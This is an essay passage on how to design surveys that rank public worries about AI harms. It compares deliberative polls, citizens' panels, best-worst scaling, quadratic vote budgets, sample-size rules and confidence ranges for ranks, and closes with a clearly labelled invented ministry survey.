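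*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared rankings from this method with a nationally representative survey on homeland security risks and found evidence that the deliberative rankings were better informed and less biased. This comes closer to testing Fishkin's implied claim than anything in New Haven, but the two procedures used different people as well as different methods. Inviting a random half of one sample to the workshops and surveying the rest would be a more convincing test.

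A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another. The second risk may be almost as bad as the first or a hundredth as bad. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* raised this problem when the US Department of Homeland Security wanted to identify the threats that stood out from the rest.

### Forums on AI

Meta, in partnership with Stanford University, has run the largest deliberative polls on AI. In October 2023, a forum considered which principles should guide how generative AI engages with users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2024]* (2024) reports 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. This sample is a much stronger basis for describing public opinion than the six volunteers who discussed overreliance with OpenAI.

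Participants received information from experts, academics and others, and discussed proposals for how chatbots should behave. They rated the proposals before and after the discussion, so the organisers must have written them in advance.

According to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought at the start that AI had a positive impact, and 54.4% thought so at the end, a net gain of about 18 people. Whether that gain is statistically significant depends on how many people changed their minds in each direction. It would be significant if 39 people became positive and 21 stopped being positive, but not if the numbers were 79 and 61.

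News during the forum could also have changed opinions, so a control group matters. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) surveyed one before and after the forum and compared its changes with the participants'. If positive views had risen by three points in the American control group, for example, the forum would account for only 1.6 of the participants' 4.6-point increase. Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of everything at the forum, so it could not show whether people became more positive because they understood AI better or because the speakers presented it favourably.

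Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents. Meta's *Community Forums* lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025).

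Neither forum included a guiding question about which harms of AI matter most. A participant in either forum whose greatest fear was an AI-assisted biological attack could have rated every proposal sincerely without that fear showing up in the results. The ratings can inform a company's decisions about its chatbots, but they don't provide a ranking of AI risks.

Citizens' panels are smaller and usually give their members more freedom, because members write the final recommendations themselves. In November 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together a People's Panel on AI, whose 11 members followed events around the AI Safety Summit. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 randomly selected citizens met over three weekends to consider Europe's approach to AI.

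Panels like these can raise concerns that no pollster had thought of, because members don't have to choose from a fixed list, but they cannot measure how common those concerns are. In a group of 11, one person makes up nine percentage points, and even a perfectly random group of 60 has a margin of error of about 13 points. Written recommendations also have no inherent order, so a reader who treats the first one as the public's top priority assumes a ranking that the panel didn't make.

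### Who sets the agenda

Briefing papers can steer people much as the list of options in a poll does. If a paper has a page on each of five AI harms, readers may take those to be the five worth discussing. Organisers of deliberative polls respond that they balance the materials carefully and that participants can question the experts. Both safeguards help with bias towards one side of a known disagreement, but are less useful when the organisers have left something out. Participants may not think to ask about AI systems that copy themselves if neither the papers nor the experts mention them.

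A deliberative poll measures change by repeating its first questionnaire at the end, so an idea that emerges during the weekend cannot appear in the main results, however many people come to support it. In a wiki survey, participants can vote on ideas that others add, but they don't have to discuss them. A deliberative poll could add a second list at the end with the harms that the small groups proposed, and report those results separately.

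Expert panels also have to be balanced on the disagreements relevant to the topic. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes a deliberative poll on reforming American democracy for which liberal and conservative political scientists compiled the proposals. Including both political camps suited that subject, but a panel on AI could have equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and still consist entirely of people who think extinction is the main danger, or entirely of people who dismiss it.

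Sponsors have even more influence because they choose the subject. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta designed its forums to collect public input on questions about its own products. Meta says it works with outside specialists in deliberation, civil society organisations and policymakers to guard against bias. Their involvement makes a fair discussion of the chosen question more likely, but participants may never discuss whether the product should exist at all. A company has understandable reasons to ask only about decisions it can make, but reports of the results should then state that limit, just as reports of a survey of chatbot users should state that it covered only users.

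Attendance is selective, too. In New Haven, only about 13% of the people interviewed took part in the weekend. Of those who came, 32.6% had been to graduate school, compared with 22.2% of those who stayed away and 12.4% of the voting population. Participants were much closer to those who stayed away in income, gender and voter registration. A disproportionate number of participants came from New Haven itself, but Farrar and colleagues found that residents of the city and of the surrounding towns changed their views in the same direction and to the same extent.

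Weighting can correct for differences in education, but not for differences that nobody measured. For example, people willing to spend a weekend hearing both sides may be unusually open to persuasion. If so, the opinion changes at a forum overstate how much the rest of the public would change their opinions, even when the participants' initial opinions match everyone else's.

Discussion may also make groups more extreme. If most people in a room already fear losing control of AI, they may hear mainly arguments that support that fear and leave more worried. Experiments on small groups have often found this pattern. However, *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more extreme, to converge or to follow their most advantaged members.

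Randomised evidence also supports this. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied discussions of American fiscal policy in randomly assigned groups. This let them compare the effects of different mixes of people, and the results did not fit the usual pattern of polarisation. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that more than 500 registered voters moved closer together across party lines after a long weekend of discussion, in a study that included a control group.

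Fishkin has a stake in the method's success, and moderators and balanced materials make these events unlike a conversation among friends. These features are also the best reply to the objection, because the organisers introduced them to prevent polarisation. An unmoderated online discussion about AI might not go as well. Even if groups didn't polarise on average, a particular group may still have done so, which is another reason to compare the rankings of several groups.

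### AI as a mediator

Moderators and small groups are expensive, and AI could replace some of the human work. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports a test of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's view. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions to choose one. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

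Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This makes the system useful for finding wording that people can accept, but using it to rank harms would add several steps between a person's views and the published result. The drafting model determines which ideas get into the candidate statements. The other model's prediction replaces a vote and may be less accurate for people with unusual opinions.

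The system also needs an aggregation rule. Tessler and colleagues used the Schulze method, which always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Suppose the 55 people in the earlier example used the machine, each draft named a different harm as the group's greatest worry, and the model predicted their rankings perfectly. The machine would select the draft about loss of skills under the Schulze method, but the one about loss of control under the Borda count. Participants would see a fluent statement of what they supposedly think, with no sign that another reasonable rule would have selected a different one.

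Participants could still object during the criticism round, which polls lack, but they may be more inclined to edit a statement than to reject its premise. An experiment could measure this by giving similar groups different first drafts and comparing their final statements. This would be especially worth doing when the subject is AI, because an AI company's model would be summarising public fears about AI companies' products.

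## A design that shows and limits the influence of the method

The method of any survey of AI harms affects the resulting ranking, because respondents have to answer a particular question about a particular list in a particular format. But a research team can randomly assign respondents within one survey to different versions of the method, measure how much the ranking changes, and report that change along with the ranking. Most of these steps are cheap in a national survey of adults, but recruiting enough people to compare the versions is expensive.

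### The decision and the list

The team first writes down the decision the ranking will inform. Suppose a ministry can pay for two new programmes against AI harms. It needs to know which harms people want the government to act on first, the last column of Dana's table. The question should therefore name the government and a period, as in "Which of these harms should the government act on first over the next two years?" This wording leaves respondents less room to choose the meaning themselves. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts picked the risks they were "most concerned about causing harm" over five years, a phrase that could fit a likely risk, a severe one or a neglected one.

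A team that wants to measure two things should ask a separate question about each, though this makes the questionnaire longer. *Using Best Worst Scaling to Investigate Perceptions of Control & Concern* did this for food risks and other dangers, measuring how worrying people found the risks separately from how much control they felt they had over them.

Before writing a list of harms, the team runs a pilot in which 300 people answer the question in their own words. If 1% of the public would name a particular harm, the chance that at least one of the 300 names it is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Two coders sort the answers independently and keep every category, however small, so that new worries aren't lost. This sorting is the most time-consuming part of the pilot.

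Few people will name a harm they have never heard of, so the team adds candidates from expert lists, such as the 24 risks in the Delphi study. It then shows the draft list to critics with opposed views, including one who thinks human extinction is the main danger and one who thinks talk of extinction is a distraction. They can suggest more harms and object to wording. The team publishes the suggestions it rejects, with its reasons.

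Each entry should name one harm, and all entries should be about equally broad. "Crime" and "fraud with cloned voices" don't belong on the same list, because the first includes the second. Remedies such as regulation should go in a separate question, since people with different fears can choose the same remedy. That may be why governance did so well in the 2023 online vote.

Reasonable people will still disagree about which 12 harms to include, so the team writes two lists that share ten harms. One group of critics picks the remaining two for list A, and their opponents pick the remaining two for list B. If respondents rank the ten shared harms in the same order on both lists, the disputed entries made little difference to that ranking.

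The main survey opens with the same question in its open form, before anyone sees a list. The answers give a second ranking that doesn't depend on the listed options, although it still depends on the coders. However, people who have just written down a worry may then be more likely to pick it from the list. To save money, the team can code a random sample of 1,000 answers.

### Best-worst scaling

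Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages with best-worst scaling, which they called MaxDiff. Respondents see a few items at a time and pick the two extremes. For the ministry, these are the harm the government should act on first and the one it should act on last. With six sets of four, each person sees all 12 harms twice and makes 12 choices. This is a short version, since Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff (Best-Worst Scaling)* describes six to fifteen sets as typical, with each item appearing two to four times.

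Suppose Dana's first set contains the four harms from her table. Going by her column on government action, she picks the grid attack as first and job loss as last. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, because the grid attack ranks above the other three harms, and fraud and loss of control both rank above job loss. Only the order of fraud and loss of control remains unknown. Asking her about every pair of 12 harms would take 66 questions.

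A simple score for a harm is the number of times people pick it as first, minus the number of times they pick it as last, divided by the number of times they see it. If 1,350 people each see fraud twice, and they pick it as first 1,080 times and last 270 times, it scores (1,080 − 270)/2,700 = 0.30.

Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, recommend designing the sets so that every item appears equally often and every pair of items appears together equally often. For 12 harms in sets of four, that takes at least 33 sets, which is too many for one person. The team can give different people different sets and keep the balance across the whole sample.

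Some evidence suggests that the method works better than ratings, though none of it concerns AI harms. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two formats for judging how positive or negative words and phrases are. When the researchers split each format's judgments into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings*, which reports a survey experiment on people's values, found that comparing pairs took longer than rating but gave more reliable results. However, reliability only means that repeated measurements agree, so a ranking can be reliable even if the list of harms favours one of them.

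Louviere and colleagues also compared the scores with behaviour. Sydney residents chose between six weekend destinations, and the scores explained 86% of the variation in the average number of trips people said they had made to each. This is encouraging, but the comparison has only six data points, one for each destination.

The method's main weakness is that its scores are relative. Louviere and colleagues point out that people asked to choose the best leader from Hitler, Mussolini and Stalin would have to pick one, although they would probably say that none was good. Likewise, people who choose between 12 grave harms have to put some last. The team can also ask which harms, if any, the government could safely leave alone.

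### Vote budgets

Best-worst scaling shows which harm a person puts first, but not by how much. A vote budget with quadratic cost is meant to measure that as well. Each respondent gets 100 credits to spend on votes, and n votes for one harm cost n² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9, and ten use the entire budget. Each extra vote for the same harm costs more than the one before, so the third adds 5 credits and the seventh adds 13.

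If every vote cost one credit, someone who wanted to give her main concern as much support as possible would spend all her credits on it. When n votes for a harm cost n² credits, an extra vote costs roughly 2n credits, so she gets the most from her credits by buying votes in proportion to her concern about each harm. Someone who cares twice as much about fraud as about job loss would buy twice as many votes for fraud. This reasoning assumes that people want to influence the result and believe that their votes will, which may not be true in an ordinary poll.

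Suppose Dana buys seven votes for the grid attack, five for fraud, four for loss of control and three for job loss. The votes cost 49 + 25 + 16 + 9 = 99 credits. She has one credit left and may buy a vote for a harm she doesn't care about, just to use it up.

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) found signs of this problem. They randomly assigned registered American voters to rate ten policy proposals, to vote for or against them with 100 credits, or to do both. Surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a proposal, perhaps because they were spending leftover credits. The table compares the groups that used only one format.

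| | Ratings | Vote budget |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent on the proposals | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Proposals that people went back and changed | 8% | 35% |
| Average score for the experience, out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Quarfoot and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that people thought harder. Some probably did, but people who run out of credits have to change earlier answers whether or not they have reconsidered them.

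People's requests for information on how to take action are stronger evidence. About 42% of strongly favourable ratings came with such a request. The vote budget divided strong supporters more finely, and those who cast four or more votes were more likely to want information than those who cast three. The company Collective Decision Engines designed both questionnaires, so a separate test was desirable.

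In 2018, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten ran an experiment with 3,551 Americans for *Who cares?*. They randomly assigned people to rate ten policies, to rate them and also say how important each issue was to them personally, or to use a vote budget. Respondents could then promise part of a $100 prize, if they won it, to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some of them had the chance to write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

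The vote budget predicted donations better than ratings did. The gap in donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was wider with the vote budget than with ratings, by 0.59 standard deviations for guns and 0.37 for immigration. Adding the importance question to the ratings widened both gaps by only about 0.2. The vote budget also predicted letters about abortion better than ratings did, but the two did about as well for letters about the minimum wage. Across the later tasks as a whole, Cavaillé and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the vote budget and ratings with an importance question.

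The vote budget also had drawbacks. People who used it had to watch a 90-second video explaining it, and 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% of those who gave ratings. Their answers were also noisier, which offset much of the gain in information. Cavaillé and colleagues didn't test whether a simpler budget, with one credit per vote, would work as well, or whether a different list of policies would change the results.

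Both experiments were about policies that people could support or oppose. Harms such as fraud have no supporters, so the results may not carry over to them. Ranking harms by total votes also gives more weight to people who worry about many harms. Someone who spends all their credits on one harm can buy ten votes, while someone who spreads them over all 12 can buy 34.

For the ministry's survey, best-worst scaling is the better main format because it is easy to explain and makes people choose. Ratings from 1 to 7 are a useful comparison because they show whether people consider a harm serious even when they rank other harms higher. A vote budget is worth the extra dropouts if the team mainly wants to know which concerns people would act on.

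### Random order and careless answers

To even out order effects, the survey software should shuffle the harms separately for each respondent, which takes almost no extra work. But shuffling doesn't remove the effect of careless answers, as Atsusaka and Kim (2025) explain in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*. They asked 1,082 Americans to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity, and estimated that about 30% answered at random.

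If the options appear in a fixed order, random answers can push the result in any direction. Shuffling the options spreads these answers evenly among them, which pulls the result towards a tie. For example, if half of the careful respondents put one of four items first and 30% of the sample answers at random, the item's share will be (0.7 × 50%) + (0.3 × 25%) = 42.5%.

To correct this, Atsusaka and Kim add an "anchor" question, a ranking task with a known correct answer. The team could ask people to order an hour, a day, a week and a year by length. One in 24 random answers will be right, so if 28.75% of people fail, about 30% are answering at random. The corrected share among careful respondents is then (42.5 − 0.3 × 25)/0.7 = 50%. Estimating what the others would have said if they had paid attention requires a further assumption.

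### How many people each version needs

Two lists and two formats make four versions, and the team assigns each respondent to one at random. A rule of thumb gives the number of people needed per version to detect a shift of size d in an answer that a share p of people choose:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

This gives 80% power at the 5% level. The survey would detect a real shift of that size four times out of five, and when there is no shift, it would wrongly find one one time in 20. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power.

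If 30% choose a harm on one list, detecting a five-point shift takes 16 × 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² = 1,344 people per version.

| Shift from 30% | People per version |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 3,730 |
| 5 points | about 1,344 |
| 10 points | about 336 |
| 15 points | about 150 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes a sample four times the size. Describing one set of answers takes fewer people than comparing two, because the sampling error comes from only one set. Louviere and colleagues cite a calculation that 510 people are enough for every estimated share to fall within five percentage points of its true value with 95% probability.

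Many surveys on AI are too small for these comparisons. In the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, the median sample was 607. A survey of that size, split in half, would reveal only shifts of about 10.5 percentage points or more from 30%.

Even 1,344 people may be too few for a team that tests every harm. If the two lists made no difference, ten independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Using a stricter 0.5% level for each test prevents most of these but requires about 2,240 people per version. A team can survey fewer people by naming a few important comparisons in advance, such as the one between the second and third harms, which matters because the ministry can fund only two.

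A shift in one harm's share also doesn't necessarily change the order. Suppose 30% choose fraud and 25% choose job loss. If list B shifts five points from fraud to job loss, fraud goes from five points ahead to five behind. Detecting this ten-point change in the lead takes about 880 people per version. If the five points go to other harms instead, fraud and job loss tie. The lead then changes by only five points, which takes about 3,500 people per version to detect. These figures assume one choice per person. Best-worst scaling collects several, so it will probably need fewer people.

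### Counting rules and ranges of ranks

Before the interviews begin, the team publishes a dated plan that names the main question, format and aggregation rule. Otherwise the team could try several rules and report whichever gave the most striking result. The plan takes little time to write, but it commits the team to those choices.

The team can rank the harms from best-worst answers by counting only first picks, subtracting last picks from first picks, or working out which harm wins each head-to-head comparison. It publishes all three rankings, says which one it had chosen as the main result, and releases the anonymised answers so that others can try different rules. It should also describe how it recruited respondents, because calling a sample "representative" is not enough. Fourteen of the papers in the review by Tahaei and colleagues claimed a representative sample, but they used the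 term inconsistently.

Each ranking also needs a margin of error. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, show how to calculate a range for each rank. Applied to a list of harms, the basic version works like this:

1. Take one harm and calculate the difference between its score and every other harm's score.
2. Put an interval around each difference, making the intervals wide enough that all of them together have a 95% chance of being right.
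3. Count the harms that are clearly ahead (a) and those that are clearly behind (b).
4. If there are k harms, the rank lies between a + 1 and k − b.

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five American areas ranked by upward mobility between generations. Trenton came third. One area was clearly ahead of it and one was clearly behind, but the other two were too close to Trenton to tell which ranked higher. Trenton's true rank could therefore be anywhere from second to fourth.

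A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and records how much each rank varies. Mogstad and colleagues warn that the simple version works badly when scores are close, as they often are for AI harms.

*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for polls in which each person picks one option. The method remains valid in small samples and for options that few people choose. The researchers tried it on the 2019 Australian Election Survey. In Greater Melbourne, their range of ranks for the Green Party contained only fourth place, while the bootstrap ranges ran from third to seventh. But in the seven least populous areas, the samples were too small for any useful conclusion. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a package for the statistical language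 R that calculates ranges of ranks, so a team doesn't have to program the method itself.

Ignoring the uncertainty can lead to poor decisions. In an experiment in the Seattle area, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for upward mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found that the mobility rates in those neighbourhoods were not statistically higher than in the others, so nobody could be confident that the families had moved to better places.

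When ranges overlap, the team can publish tiers instead of exact ranks. The top tier contains every harm whose range includes first place. Lower tiers are harder to draw because items in adjacent tiers can have scores that don't differ significantly. In a survey by Louviere and colleagues, marketing academics compared more than 70 journals, and a difference of 5.5 points between two scores counted as significant. The third tier ran from 80.3 down to 74.7, and the *Journal of Advertising* led the fourth with 71.7. It scored significantly lower than the two best journals in the third tier, but not the other two.

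A partial order avoids this problem by ranking one harm above another only when the difference is clear and leaving other pairs undecided. It is more accurate than tiers but harder to read. A sensible compromise is to publish a top tier for general readers and a table of ranges for everyone else.

### An invented report

Suppose the team surveys 5,400 adults for the ministry, with 1,350 in each version. The table shows the 95% ranges for four of the ten shared harms, ranked among those ten.

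| Harm | Best-worst, list A | Best-worst, list B | Ratings, list A | Ratings, list B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on the power grid | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Job loss | 4–6 | 4–6 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Loss of control over AI systems | 3–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 | 4–7 |

The team's summary could read: "Attacks on the power grid and fraud with cloned voices are in the top tier on both lists and in both formats. We cannot tell from the survey which of these two harms ranks higher. Job loss is also in the top tier when people rate each harm separately, but not when they have to choose between harms."

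The ministry can fund its two programmes without worrying about the format. If it later finds money for a third, the best-worst answers favour loss of control, while the ratings favour job loss. People seem to consider job loss very serious but want the government to deal with some other harms first. The ministry asked what to do first, and the team's plan named best-worst scaling as the main format, so loss of control has the better claim. The report should still mention the ratings, because they suggest that ignoring job loss would disappoint many people.

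The ranges cover only sampling error within each version. Across all four versions, job loss could rank anywhere from first to sixth, and most of that uncertainty comes from the format. An ordinary poll of 5,400 people using one format would have reported a narrow range that left out the uncertainty due to format.

### Objections and a cheaper version

If each interview costs $5, comparing four versions costs $27,000, while using a single version costs $6,750. The extra $20,250 is hard to justify for a newspaper story, but it is small compared with the cost of a national programme that tackles the wrong harm.

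Long questionnaires also tire people, and tired respondents give careless answers. Random assignment keeps the questionnaire short because each person sees only one list and one format. A respondent in the best-worst group answers the open question, makes 12 choices and completes two short checks. If everyone used every format, the study could recruit fewer people, but their answers would probably be worse, and earlier formats might influence answers to later ones.

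Policymakers often want one list, so the team can put the main ranking first and mark the ties. Officials who must choose between tied risks can use other information, such as what each programme would cost or whether anyone else is already dealing with the harm. Inventing an exact order would hide the fact that officials are still making this choice.

The most serious objection is that no neutral list exists, so two lists may only contain two sets of biases. That is true, and randomisation can't reveal the effect of a harm that nobody included. But if critics who disagree each choose part of a list and the same harms still come first, neither side can easily blame the other's entries for the result. If the results differ, readers learn which entries made the difference. Publishing the questionnaire also lets anyone with a better list run the same test on it.

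A team with more funding could add a deliberative stage, inviting a random part of the sample to discuss the harms and then asking them the same questions again. The team would have to vary the briefing materials as well as the list of harms.

A team with little money can survey 1,000 people and spend its one comparison on the list, because the choice of options produced some of the largest effects in earlier experiments, whereas ratings and rankings often gave similar overall orders. The minimum version has five steps:

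1. Ask everyone the open question first, and code at least 300 answers.
2. Randomly give half of the sample list A and the other half list B, shuffling the harms for each person.
3. Ask people to choose their top three harms and put them in order.
4. Count the answers by first choices, by top-three mentions, and by giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Name the main rule in advance.
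5. Publish the questionnaire, the anonymised answers, and a top tier for each list.

This design needs no special software and takes respondents a few minutes. With 500 people per list, it would detect a shift of about eight percentage points from 30%. It could easily miss smaller shifts, so similar results from both lists wouldn't prove that the list had no effect.
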